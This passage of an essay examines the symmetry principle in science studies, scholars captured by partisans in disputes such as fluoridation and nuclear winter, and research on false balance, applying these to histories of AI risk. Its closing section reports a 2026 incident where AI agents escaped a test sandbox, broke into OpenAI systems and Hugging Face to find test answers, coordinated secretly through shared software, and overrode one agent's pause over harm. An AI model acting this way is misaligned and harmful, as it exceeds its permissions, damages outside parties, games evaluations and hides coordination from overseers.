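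The essayist in Science Creative Quarterly imagines a more worrying case. A denier writes a detailed sociology of climate science, covering its grant committees, journals and hiring panels, and shows that dissent would ruin a scientist's career, but never asks what part the natural world played in the consensus. The essayist considers this "entirely consistent" with the symmetry principle. Such an account would still conflict with the strong programme as a whole, because Bloor did not want evidence left out. It would also have to examine the deniers' own funders and careers in the same way. But a reader who had never heard of Bloor might not notice either omission.

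### Could constructivists answer denial?

The charge that constructivism left scholars with nothing to say is better supported. Latour wrote that it burned his tongue to call global warming a fact, which is some evidence for the charge, and Harry Collins and Robert Evans had described the difficulty in 2002 as the problem of extension. If expertise is only a status that people grant one another, it is hard to say who should be left out of a technical argument, so anyone can prolong it indefinitely. Demeritt's example is a petition against the climate consensus signed by more than 17,000 people, including some Nobel laureates. Its organiser, Frederick Seitz, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, but his field was solid-state physics. Collins and Evans would say that he had the same right as any citizen to argue about climate policy, but no special standing on whether greenhouse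 gases were warming the planet.

Camargo sees a different weakness. He argues that STS scholars assume scientists are trying to find things out, however biased or mistaken they may be, so their methods fail when a company pays for research to protect its product. He recommends agnotology, the historian Robert Proctor's name for the study of how people manufacture ignorance and doubt.

The assumption looks like a habit that scholars can drop. Collins and colleagues point out that sociologists can find out whether experts agree without becoming climate experts, because agreement is something sociologists study. Weinel, who had written his doctoral thesis on the South African dispute over HIV drugs, used this approach to describe the dispute as a "counterfeit scientific controversy". President Thabo Mbeki delayed treatment after listening to scientists who lacked the relevant expertise, and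 Camargo puts the resulting deaths at an estimated 300,000.

The symmetry principle does not prevent historians from identifying deliberate efforts to spread doubt. A historian of smoking can ask the same questions of cancer researchers and cigarette makers, including what they knew and whom they hoped to persuade. The answers will be very different, because the industry's internal documents show that it spread doubt deliberately. Luntz's memo is similar evidence, since he wrote that the debate was closing and then explained how to make it look open.

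Another reply, from Demeritt, is that the sceptics disliked the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, for political reasons but hid those reasons behind technical complaints about the science. One can condemn that as dishonest politics without settling any philosophical question about truth. He also blames politicians who promised that science would decide policy for them, because this left their opponents with nothing to attack except the science. The United States spent more than $16 billion on the first ten years of a climate research programme and came no closer to political agreement.

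Demeritt is less impressed by Latour's remedy, a "parliament of things" in which scientists, politicians, economists and moralists decide together what belongs in the common world. He cannot see what the scientists would contribute as scientists. He also notes that Latour refuses to give general principles for telling good constructions from bad ones, which someone arguing with Luntz would want.

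Stamenkovic is much harsher and accuses Latour of relying on climate science while undermining its objectivity. Some of the evidence is strained. Stamenkovic says Latour contradicts himself by calling the human origin of climate change probably the best documented object of knowledge we have, then writing that science is far from having "indisputable certitude", but most climate scientists could accept both statements. A better criticism is that Latour tends to cite the agreement among climate scientists where one would expect him to cite the warming. Someone who relies on agreement alone will struggle to answer opponents who produce 17,000 signatures. Wrangel and Čaušević (2021), in *Critiquing Latour's explanation of climate change denial*, argue that even Latour's later theory of why people deny climate change risks reproducing the denial.

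Constructivism did leave some scholars, including Latour, struggling to respond, but others with the same training found answers, though slowly. Collins and Evans published their proposal 26 years after Bloor's book, and in 2017 they were still complaining that colleagues at the centre of the field would not accept it.

### A closed argument and an open one

Latour's essay ends by discussing thinking machines, but not their dangers. He quotes Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, in which Turing considers the objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him. Latour concluded that we do not master what we have made, a view closer to Wiener's than to Samuel's.

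Latour's fear about climate science is harder to apply to AI. Luntz's advice was dishonest because he could see the debate closing and wanted the public to think it was open. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is an open question, and a historian who says so is reporting the state of the evidence. The fear still applies to what is settled. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Hinton and LeCun disagree about what this means but not about whether it happened. A book can explain why one man sees a conspiracy and the other a leaky sandbox without casting doubt on the hack. If it made the hack itself seem doubtful, by dwelling on who had publicised it and why, it would do the kind of harm that worried Latour.

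Latour's purpose before 2003, to free people from claims accepted as facts too early, applies to AI as well. Some people present human extinction as certain and others present human control as certain, but the evidence doesn't yet justify either claim. Latour thought that excessive distrust had replaced excessive confidence as the problem in the climate dispute, whereas the AI debate has both. A historian who stresses uncertainty to calm the alarmists may reassure people who would rather not think about the danger, and one who plays down the uncertainty to avoid this may help the alarmists.

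Latour was mainly attacking critics who debunk what they dislike and protect what they cherish, not symmetric histories. A historian who examines LeCun's calm as closely as Hinton's fear does neither, though her readers may still think less of any belief once they have seen its history. The tobacco companies bought one-sided sociology when they needed it, so people who want to dismiss AI warnings, or to inflate them, probably don't depend on even-handed historians, though they may find them convenient to quote.

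## Which side gains when a scholar treats a live dispute even-handedly?

Even-handed treatment usually helps the side that scientists take less seriously, according to Scott, Richards and Martin (1990), who saw this happen with their own work. *Captives of Controversy* describes how partisans used the three researchers' studies of disputes that were still going on. All three had set out to be neutral but ended up feeling that one side had captured them.

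### Three captured researchers

Pam Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, a centre for diagnosing livestock diseases not yet present in Australia. The government approved it in 1974, but few people took an interest until 1981, when farmers learned that the national research agency, CSIRO, had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus. An outbreak would have closed Australia's export markets for meat and livestock. The laboratory's supporters called the farmers irrational and emotional. Scott, who had no stake in the matter, examined the supporters' own decisions and found that they too involved politics and value judgements.

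The laboratory's opponents called her work scholarly, circulated her papers and invited her to address farmers' groups. Its supporters said she had started from a conclusion and then looked for evidence, and one of them wrote of "dung beetles digging in the droppings of time". It is hard to tell how much of this was a reaction to symmetry. Most agencies would dislike a history that exposed the politics behind their plans, whether or not it followed Bloor's principle of symmetry.

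Brian Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to reduce tooth decay. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and 36 replied, with little difference between the two sides. But some opponents of fluoridation then sent him many articles, names and comments, and no supporter did. He interviewed 11 leading supporters and 6 leading opponents in Australia and sent them all a draft paper. Later he asked partisans to comment on his book manuscript.

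| Martin's request | Supporters who commented | Opponents who commented |
|---|---|---|
| Draft paper | 0 of 11 | 5 of 6 |
| Book manuscript | 4 of 12 | 3 of 3 |

Two of the 11 supporters answered the first request. One said he wanted nothing to do with the paper, and the other asked Martin to leave his name out. If supporters and opponents had been equally willing to comment, the probability that all five commenters would be opponents would have been 6 in 6,188, or about one in a thousand.

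So the difference was probably not luck, but symmetry may not have caused all of it. Martin had also given a talk about the suppression of scientists who opposed fluoridation. One professor, who had seen a report of the talk, said in his interview with Martin that he already knew what the study would conclude.

Edward Groth had a similar experience, though he lacked Martin's reputation and Bloor had not yet published his rules. In the early 1970s Groth examined the evidence on both sides of the fluoridation dispute for a doctoral thesis. Opponents of fluoridation eagerly gave him information, supporters tried to discredit him, and he left the subject.

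Evelleen Richards studied the dispute over vitamin C as a cancer treatment. The Nobel laureate Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that very large doses could control cancer or relieve its symptoms, but two trials at the Mayo Clinic gave negative results. Richards compared how doctors had evaluated vitamin C with how they had evaluated two treatments that were more orthodox. Pauling called her paper "fine", and Cameron said he might have written it himself.

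Charles Moertel, one of the Mayo Clinic oncologists, admired the part of Richards's paper that traced the case for vitamin C to social and economic causes. He called the part that did the same for orthodox cancer medicine a diatribe and an endorsement of quacks. His letter is the best evidence in the three studies that even-handedness itself gave offence, because he objected to Richards's method only when she applied it to his own side.

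Pauling's institute gave Richards an office, a photocopier and several months' access to its files. The editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine* was too busy to see her, and the National Cancer Institute offered her an hour with a stand-in. Her 1986 *New Scientist* article on the second Mayo Clinic trial publicised criticisms that Pauling had been unable to publish in the mainstream medical or scientific literature. He began citing her work in lectures on the Mayo Clinic "fraud". After a newspaper reported her first paper, members of the public wrote to her, some asking for advice about their medication.

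She had read Pauling's private letters but few of his opponents' papers. This unequal access biased her evidence, though not simply in his favour, because readers could inspect his side's motives much more closely than theirs.

### "Almost always more useful"

Scott and colleagues concluded that an "epistemologically symmetrical" study, one that examines both sides' claims to knowledge in the same way, is "almost always more useful" to whichever side has less cognitive authority (the standing to be believed on a technical question). They added that this side is also more likely to try to recruit the researcher.

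Even-handed treatment helped the opponents of fluoridation mostly because earlier scholarship had favored its supporters. Nearly every earlier sociologist of fluoridation had assumed that it was scientifically correct and asked what was wrong with the people who opposed it. Their answers included poor education, alienation and confusion. When Martin asked the same questions about both sides, the opponents had little to lose, because sociologists had been asking these questions about them for decades, while the supporters lost their exemption from them. A neutral author is also a better ally than a partisan, since people can quote her as an independent authority.

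One example in the article fits the rule poorly. James Petersen and Gerald Markle studied the dispute over laetrile, another unorthodox cancer treatment, with an approach they called "causal, impartial and symmetrical". The American Cancer Society, which opposed laetrile, then used their work. Scott and colleagues answer that Petersen and Markle were not symmetrical enough, because they dwelt on the "political" tactics of laetrile's supporters and the "scientific" tactics of its opponents, and carefully avoided suggesting that the two sides were similarly legitimate.

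The complaint about tactics is fair, but the one about legitimacy is not, at least under Bloor's rule, which allows a historian to say who was right. If a study stops counting as symmetrical once its author sides with orthodoxy, that would explain why symmetrical studies rarely help orthodoxy. Petersen and Markle's disclaimer may even have made their work safe for the American Cancer Society to use.

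### A warning from eminent scientists

The farmers and the opponents of fluoridation were both warning of a danger, which might suggest that even-handed scholars help people who raise alarms, but Martin's study of nuclear winter suggests the opposite.

In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated that smoke from fires in a nuclear war could absorb a large fraction of sunlight. A group that included Carl Sagan then calculated that the ground would cool drastically, because the smoke would block sunlight but let heat escape to space. The ecologist Paul Ehrlich and his colleagues raised the possibility of human extinction.

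Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, did not try to judge who was right. He argued that the early papers made a series of assumptions that emphasised the worst case. The scenario for a 100-megatonne war involved 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities, each of just the right size, though many people took it to mean 100 bombs on 100 cities. Ehrlich's paper mentioned extinction only in its summary and conclusion, and it did not consider places like Tasmania, a southern island with plenty of hydroelectric power and sheep.

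Martin examined the theory's critics as well. They had built no models of their own, and some compared the smoke to volcanic dust without allowing for how differently soot absorbs sunlight. He also noticed that people on both sides were doing what they had done for years, with Ehrlich warning of environmental disaster and John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, attacking such warnings. But Martin gave more space to the proponents' assumptions because the proponents had more scientific standing.

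Martin (1998) recalled in *Captivity and Commitment* that when he circulated drafts of the paper, a prominent critic of the theory welcomed it and more than one proponent was hostile. This fits the rule, because the proponents had the backing of prestigious journals and scientific committees, while their opponents included the US Department of Defense, which was powerful but had less authority on the climate.

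The proponents may also have had reasons to dislike Martin's work that predated his 1988 study. Martin (1982), in *Critique of nuclear extinction*, had found little or no scientific basis for the idea that a nuclear war could kill most or all of the world's population. Barrie Pittock, the theory's most prominent promoter in Australia, complained in *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (1984) that terms like "doomsday beliefs" showed a lack of respect for sincere and thoughtful people. Martin does not name the hostile readers of his draft, so we can't tell whether they were reacting to his even-handedness or to his earlier work.

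### Authority, money and power

In 1998 Martin listed cases he considered compatible with the rule. Besides the three original disputes and nuclear winter, they included two studies of the paranormal and one of repetitive strain injury (RSI). In one of the paranormal studies, Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch had declared themselves neutral about whether psychic phenomena exist. Parapsychologists commended their paper, and critics of parapsychology accused them of "selective reporting".

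Martin and Gabriele Bammer set out to write a symmetrical study of repetitive strain injury (RSI) that would help the side with more authority. In Australia in the 1980s, that was the workers' side, which held that RSI was a real injury caused by work. Companies and governments, which wanted to pay injured workers less, had more money and power. Martin and Bammer decided that the companies and governments were more likely to make use of the study.

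Ashmore (1996), in *Ending Up on the Wrong Side*, describes a similar problem. A dying smoker sues a tobacco company for not printing health warnings on its packets in the 1960s, when he says it should have known the facts. A symmetrical scholar has learned not to project later knowledge onto people in the past, so her analysis seems to support the company. Ashmore found the same difficulty in a dispute over whether the people behind the space shuttle should have known how cold affects its O-ring seals.

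Martin replied that a tobacco company, however rich, has less authority than its opponents on smoking and health, so the rule predicts that an even-handed study would help it. Ashmore's example looks like a counterexample only if one assumes that such studies help the poor and weak. Martin thought critics had confused the issue by writing about "underdogs", a word he and his co-authors had not used.

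He is right about that, but it is easy to decide which side lacked authority once you know which side gained. NASA's engineers presumably had a lot of authority on O-rings before the accident and much less afterwards. In a proper test, someone would rate each side's authority before learning how the partisans had reacted.

| Dispute | Who warned of a danger | Who had more cognitive authority | Who welcomed the study or seemed likelier to use it |
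|---|---|---|---|
| Animal laboratory | Farmers and some scientists | The laboratory's supporters | The people giving the warning |
| Fluoridation | Opponents of fluoridation | Supporters of fluoridation | The people giving the warning |
| Nuclear winter | Atmospheric scientists and ecologists | The same scientists | A critic of the warning |
| RSI | People who said work caused it | The same people | Companies and governments that wanted to pay less |

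If the rule holds, even-handed histories help those who sound the alarm in some disputes and those who dismiss it in others. For AI risk, the side that would gain depends on who has cognitive authority about AI, which is harder to determine than it was for fluoride.

### Is neutrality still worth attempting?

In *Captives and victims*, Collins (1991) thought Scott and colleagues were "almost entirely right" about what happens to neutral scholars, but wrong to conclude that trying to be neutral is pointless. He saw neutrality as a rule about how to do research, which a scholar can follow while knowing that her results will help one side. He compared such a scholar to a sociologist whose careful research shows that social problems are worse than they appear. Defenders of the government will call the sociologist a subversive, and if she accepts the label, she makes her work easier to ignore.

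In their reply to Collins, the three argued that nobody can choose a method neutrally if they know whom it usually helps. They also pointed out that a scholar's method affects who will talk to her. The second argument is stronger. Collins can accept that his work will help one side more than the other, but Richards's evidence was lopsided before she had finished her research, and good intentions could not get her access to the other side's files. Historians of long-dead scientists mostly avoid this problem, but a historian of AI risk in 2026 faces it because the labs can decide which outsiders see their records.

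Collins worried that charlatans might use research like his on parapsychology. The three replied that this worried them less, since people negotiate who counts as a charlatan. That is a poor answer given that cancer patients were writing to one of them about their medication.

The argument resumed in 1996 in a special issue of *Social Studies of Science*. By Martin's account, several contributors thought the 1990 article urged scholars to choose a side, and some of them thought it meant the weaker side. He replied that it had not urged this, and that "almost always" did not mean "always". He was right about "almost always", but his critics had some excuse for their reading. He also wrote that the article had made no major point about whether scholars should be neutral, yet in 1991 he and his co-authors had told Collins that arguing against neutrality as a rule of method was "precisely our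 aim".

In *The Politics of Symmetry*, Pels (1996) argues that scholars present symmetry as a general procedure when it is itself a political attempt to reposition a dispute. He recommends a "weak asymmetry" between truth and error, and wants scholars to keep a professional distance from both neutrality and partisanship. Martin found this too abstract and asked how much independence scholars could have when militaries, governments and companies fund so much research. It would help to know whether a weakly asymmetric history is less useful to the side with less authority, as the laetrile studies hint it might be.

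Brian Wynne objected that both camps in this argument treat "sides" as fixed. In *SSK's identity parade*, Wynne (1996) prefers to ask how people come to have the identities and interests they bring to a dispute. Martin thought such objections were picky and that his rule was still "a fairly reliable starting point", but his own cases give Wynne some support. Scott found that the laboratory's opponents wanted different things from her work. In the nuclear winter dispute, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider came to think that "nuclear autumn" was a better description but denied that this was a rejection of the theory's basic points, so it isn't obvious which side they were on.

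In *Beyond Epistemology*, Jasanoff (1996) accepts that people use studies of science for political ends. She thinks scholars can engage in politics better by examining how knowledge and social order develop together than by identifying with apparent winners or losers. This may be good advice about what to study, but partisans could still quote the results.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is suggestive but thin. Martin wrote in 1998 that none of his cases went directly against the rule, but he had picked the cases, and he or his co-authors had carried out five of the seven studies. They were also reporting how people had reacted to their own work. Nobody independent checked how symmetrical the studies were, and the laetrile example depends on that.

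None of the three papers measured any effect on public belief. Partisans praised and circulated them, which shows that they expected the papers to help, but the papers may not have changed anyone's mind. Richards had little success with officials. The US Office of Technology Assessment left her work out of its draft report on unconventional cancer treatments, although she had told the office it was relevant.

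The rule is best read as a prediction about which partisans will welcome an even-handed study. There is almost no evidence that it also predicts which side will win the argument.

### Scholars in the witness box

Court cases are useful here because they end in a decision. In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, decided that biology pupils should hear about intelligent design, the idea that an intelligent cause best explains some features of living things. Parents sued, and in 2005 the sociologist Steve Fuller, who now welcomes post-truth, testified for the board. As Scott and colleagues would have expected, the side with less cognitive authority had recruited a scholar of science.

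Fuller's testimony did the board little good. In December 2005 Judge John E. Jones III ruled that intelligent design was not science and that the board's policy was unconstitutional. One reason he cited was Fuller's agreement that intelligent design aimed to change the ground rules of science. The historian William Lynch (not the Lynch who objected to loose uses of "symmetry"), in *Behind the Screens* (2021), cites a judgement by Gary Edmond and David Mercer that Fuller's strategy seems to have done less for intelligent design than for his own public advocacy. The case shows that a losing side can recruit a scholar without gaining much from him, but it is a weak test of what an even-handed history would do, because Fuller was arguing for one side.

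Tobacco companies recruited historians on a much larger scale, and dozens testified for them in American lawsuits by smokers. Robert Proctor, who testified against the companies, summed up their defence in the title of a 2006 article, "Everyone knew but no one had proof". In his account, the companies argued that the public had heard for decades that smoking was dangerous, so smokers had chosen the risk. They also argued that scientists had still been debating the evidence, so the companies had not hidden an established fact.

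The claim about scientists is close to the argument that troubled Ashmore. It sounds like good historical practice because the historian refuses to judge the 1950s by what people learned later. But a symmetric history would also cover what the companies' own researchers had told them, and a witness who answers only the questions a company's lawyers ask can leave that out.

Ashmore's problem is therefore smaller than it looks. A symmetric historian cannot use the fact that smoking is deadly to argue that a tobacco company must have known it was, but she can argue that the company should have known because the evidence was in its files. Juries have found for smokers in some cases and for companies in others, and the verdicts alone don't show how much the historians contributed.

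An AI company sued over an accident could hire a historian to testify, truthfully, that experts in 2026 disagreed about the danger. The injured party's lawyers would need to find out what the company's own engineers had warned it about, and when.

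## What does research on false balance show about giving two sides equal weight?

Saying that experts disagree can mislead people, even when it's true, if nearly all the experts are on one side. For more than twenty years critics have accused journalists of misleading readers about climate change in this way, and psychologists have tested how readers react to such coverage. Nobody seems to have run similar experiments with history books, so this research is the closest evidence on whether even-handed histories mislead.

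### What the newspapers printed

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, searched the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Wall Street Journal* for news stories about global warming published between 1988 and 2002. They found 3,543, not counting letters and opinion pieces, and took every sixth one, for a sample of 636. Of these, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming. Of the 340, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35% covered both views but emphasised the human contribution, which the Boykoffs considered closest to what scientists were saying.

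The 53% leaves out the stories that never discussed causes. Measured against the whole sample, about 28% of stories were balanced in this sense.

In 1988 and 1989 most newspaper stories stressed the human contribution to global warming. Then a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople began appearing in the news, just as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published its first report. After 1989 balanced coverage became the norm, and newspapers presented the two sides as evenly matched while scientific agreement was growing. In 1995 the *Washington Post* quoted a London weather forecaster who expected the greenhouse theory to be remembered as the century's biggest scientific gaffe.

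Reporters quote both sides partly because most have neither the time nor the training to check who is right. Max Boykoff added in Nieman Reports' *The Disconnect of News Reporting From Scientific Evidence* that shrinking budgets had left many newsrooms with generalists instead of specialists.

The Boykoffs called their approach social constructionist, but they still used the IPCC's reports as the standard for judging newspapers. Their work is another counterexample to the charge that constructivism left scholars unable to answer climate denial.

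The Boykoffs' other finding is weaker. Of 367 stories about what to do, 78% gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones, and they called this biased too. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) objects that they had merged what scientists find with what people ought to do about it. By 2008 Max Boykoff was making the same distinction, criticising the moderator of a presidential debate for asking in one question whether climate change was a serious threat and whether humans caused it.

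The objection is good and applies to AI. Two-sided coverage of whether OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face would be false balance, because nobody seriously disputes that they did. But whether governments should slow AI development depends partly on what people value, so presenting two sides of that question isn't necessarily false balance.

The 2004 paper is not good evidence of how the press behaves now, though people still cite it as such. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled 4,856 articles published between 2005 and 2019 by 17 newspapers in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. They excluded 2,194 that took no view on the causes of climate change. About 90% of the rest represented the science accurately.

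| | Boykoff and Boykoff | McAllister and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1988–2002 | 2005–2019 |
| Articles on causes | 340 | 2,662 |
| Mainly or only the human contribution | 41% | 90% |
| Balanced | 53% | 6% |
| Mainly doubt about the human contribution | 6% | 4% |

Balanced articles nearly disappeared, but the share that mainly cast doubt hardly changed. The comparison is rough, because McAllister and colleagues included letters and editorials and covered only two of the original four newspapers. They also counted some articles as accurate that took human-caused warming for granted, such as a report on a senator's plans for an emissions bill. Still, these differences can't easily explain such a large drop in balanced articles. The share of accurate articles was lowest in 2010, at 82%, after hackers had released emails between climate scientists. It was also low at some conservative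 papers, including Canada's *National Post*, at 71%.

Even after journalists stopped giving both sides equal weight, they still covered people who publicly reject the climate consensus, whom researchers call contrarians. In *Beyond false balance*, Brüggemann and Engesser (2017) examined 936 articles from 2011 and 2012 in five countries. Only 2–4% of articles challenged any given part of the consensus, but nearly a fifth mentioned or quoted contrarians. More than 69% of the articles that did so put them in a negative light, for instance by noting their lack of expertise in climate science, which Brüggemann and Engesser call "dismissive quotation". The few writers who sympathised with contrarians tended to repeat their arguments without quoting them, which the researchers call "protective omission".

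Counting who gets quoted would therefore have been misleading. The *Guardian* often quoted contrarians to dismiss them, so it would have looked friendlier to denial than a paper whose columnist denied climate change himself. One such columnist, Christopher Booker of the *Daily Telegraph*, wrote 48% of the 77 British articles in the sample that challenged the consensus.

### What readers conclude

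None of these researchers measured what newspaper readers came to believe, so the claim that balance misled the public needs other evidence. The best-known evidence comes from Imundo (2021), who ran three experiments with the psychologist David Rapp at Northwestern University. Reading contrarian views on climate change lowered participants' estimates of how far experts agree, whether those views appeared alone or with the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian was an expert. But participants who then read a statement of where most experts stood showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the science.

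These results show that putting the consensus view beside the contrarian view was not enough to prevent harm. The contrarian view was also harmful on its own, so the results don't show that equal treatment caused the harm.

In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp suggests that some readers faced with two sides choose the more comforting one, and stop worrying if someone says there is nothing to worry about. If this were common, even-handed accounts of any danger would tend to favour dismissal. But this is Rapp's interpretation, and disputes over vaccines suggest the opposite.

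False balance can help people who dismiss a danger or people who exaggerate one, depending on which of them has little expert support. In disputes over vaccines and paracetamol, it favours alarm. Researchers who gave people balanced newspaper articles on the discredited link between vaccines and autism found that readers thought experts were less certain there was no link. *Paracetamol in pregnancy* (2026) describes the same fault in coverage of a September 2025 announcement, in which journalists presented the US President's warnings about the painkiller and scientists' rebuttals as equally valid.

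Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested how much it helps to tell readers exactly what experts think. Koehler gave 402 Americans the results of a poll of leading economists. Each participant saw one of four statements and the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them how the comments had been chosen.

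People who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists, even though the exact figures were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects appeared mainly on the two issues where economists agreed. The comments made little difference on the two issues that divided them, including whether automation was a central reason for stagnant wages.

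Koehler's results are compatible with Imundo's, though they look less hopeful. Koehler compared people who saw figures and comments with people who saw only the figures. A statement of expert agreement could undo the harm from a contrarian argument and still be less effective than it would have been alone.

Giving the better-supported side more speakers doesn't seem to reduce the other side's influence. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. Some saw three advocates of vaccination and three deniers, and others saw five advocates and one denier. The discussion made viewers less willing to be vaccinated, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that outnumbering the denier lessened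 this effect, even when all the guests spoke. Most viewers in the two larger experiments could recall the exact number of guests on each side, so they had noticed the imbalance.

A warning beforehand did help slightly. In those two experiments, some students first read a short explanation of false balance, which didn't say whether the coming discussion would be falsely balanced. Their intention to be vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine fell less than other students'. In the last experiment, the warning did not clearly protect their general attitude to the vaccine.

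### From perceived agreement to belief

Much of this research measures what people think experts believe. People's own beliefs seem harder to change. In *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025), Logemann, Rode and colleagues reanalysed two American experiments on climate misinformation. In the smaller one, with 207 people, everyone first learned that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. A week later, half of them saw a website for a petition on which 31,487 American scientists supposedly denied it. On average, this group estimated the agreement among climate scientists at 83%, and the others at 90%. In the larger experiment, with 755 people, the figures were 63% and 72%.

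In both experiments, support for action on climate change was about 0.2 points lower among people who saw the misinformation, but this difference was distinguishable from chance only in the larger one. The first experiment used a seven-point scale, so the difference there was slight. The researchers argue that misinformation can affect people's views directly, and also indirectly by lowering perceived agreement, which then weakens belief, worry and support for action. Only the larger experiment showed this indirect effect.

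Correcting people's impressions of scientific agreement may likewise do little to change their wider attitudes. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports that a message about the consensus raised perceived agreement in every country, by almost half a standard deviation overall. But Logemann and colleagues note that German studies found little or no effect on wider attitudes to climate change. On vaccination, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) reports that messages about scientific agreement raised perceived consensus by about ten percentage points, but found no causal evidence that this increased support for vaccination.

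The effect of false balance also depends on people's politics. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, found that falsely balanced coverage lowered perceived consensus on climate change most among supporters of free markets. A history of AI risk would probably also affect some readers more than others, but we can't infer from climate politics which ones.

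On this evidence, false balance reliably distorts what people think experts believe, but it usually has a smaller effect on what people believe themselves. The students in Schmid and colleagues' study are a partial exception, since the discussion clearly made them less willing to be vaccinated. But they had never heard of the disease before, and people with settled opinions may be harder to sway.

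### Weight-of-evidence reporting

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody, whose proposal Koehler quotes, wanted journalists to find out where most of the evidence and expert opinion lay and tell their readers, while still describing the opposing view accurately. She did not ask them to decide who was right. The BBC's governing body and the American broadcaster NPR have adopted similar rules.

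A journalist can follow this advice only if she can find out what experts think. On climate change she can, because researchers have surveyed scientists and their published papers, and the IPCC regularly assesses the evidence. On AI risk, experts disagree much more, and people also disagree about who counts as an expert. If the journalist guesses how many experts hold each view, she is relying on her own judgement, which Dunwoody's method was meant to avoid.

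She also has to say which question the experts answered. The share of experts who think AI agents can deceive people doesn't show how many expect human extinction. If she cited the first as support for the second, she would help those who sound the alarm. If she used doubts about extinction as a reason to ignore deception, she would help those who dismiss AI risk.

An accurate report of expert opinion can leave readers with a justified belief that later proves false. A careful reporter in 1975, for example, would have correctly told readers that most experts saw little future in neural networks. This isn't a flaw in her method, since she could only report what experts thought at the time.

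### Does the comparison with history hold?

A news story about a scientific dispute usually tells readers what to believe now, while a history explains why people believed what they did. But people read both with the same habits, and they may take a history's careful treatment of a view as a sign that the view deserves support.

Koehler's experiment suggests that this is hard to prevent. His participants knew how he had selected the comments and still let the comments influence them. Reader A took the historian's silence as a hint against the warning. Ideally she would ignore that hint once she learned that the historian never says who was right, but she may ignore only some of it. The warning that Schmid and colleagues gave their students offers some hope that a preface would help, but the students read it immediately before the discussion, whereas people may read a history's preface long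 before the relevant passage or see the passage quoted without it.

Historians face another difficulty because they have to repeat the claims they study. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) found that a single repetition made such claims seem truer, even to people who accepted climate science. A history of a failed scare might repeat its central claim dozens of times. But discussing a bad idea doesn't always help it. When Logemann and Tomczyk showed 395 people one of three news reports, those who saw the one on COVID conspiracy theories gave higher estimates of consensus than the others. Perhaps the theories made the mainstream view look more solid by contrast, though that is a guess.

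False balance differs from the symmetry principle in what it treats equally. A falsely balanced reporter gives two positions equal standing as answers to a question, whereas the symmetry principle requires only that historians explain both positions by the same types of cause. A historian can therefore explain the views of climate scientists and contrarians in the same way and still state that nearly all climate scientists accept human-caused warming.

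Page counts are also less informative for a history than for a news story. A reporter has good reason to give a tiny scientific minority little space, but a historian may need to give it a lot because it influenced a government or turned out to be right, as the Göttingen researchers did about aircraft wings.

Journalists have one protection that symmetric historians lack. Reporters who practise dismissive quotation can describe the lobbying behind the contrarians without discussing the climate scientists' circumstances. Readers then see social causes for only one side's views, which probably helps them remember which side has the evidence. A historian who follows the symmetry principle has to describe the scientists' institutions and interests too, and some readers will take this as a reason to doubt the science. She can also tell readers how far the experts agree, which Imundo's results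 suggest would help.

None of these experiments tested that directly, because participants read arguments for and against a claim, not explanations of why people believed it. A better test would give some people a symmetric history of a dispute and others a one-sided one. Some people in each group would also read a statement of expert opinion. Climate change would be a good subject, since researchers could compare readers' estimates of expert agreement with the real figure.

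## Where does expert opinion on AI risk stand, and whom would an even-handed account help?

Experts largely agree that AI agents have attacked computers they had no permission to access, but they disagree widely about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. An even-handed history could therefore help either those who dismiss AI risk or those who sound the alarm, depending on which of these claims it covers and who reads it.

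"AI risk" covers many claims, and by December 2026 events had settled some of them. The biggest open question is about misaligned AI, or AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

| Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents can get out of a test environment and attack outside systems. | Borne out |
| A machine will surpass human intelligence by 2000, or by the end of 2025. | Failed |
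| AI progress will soon stall. | Failed |
| The AI models of mid-2026 posed a high risk of catastrophe. | Probably false |
| Misaligned AI will cause a catastrophe in the coming decades. | Open |

### What the agents did

During security tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were looking for answers to the test. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

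Agents working on separate tasks were not supposed to discuss anything with one another, but they found a way to leave messages in shared internal software and began dividing up the work. One agent noted in its written reasoning that the task did not permit harm to real systems, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

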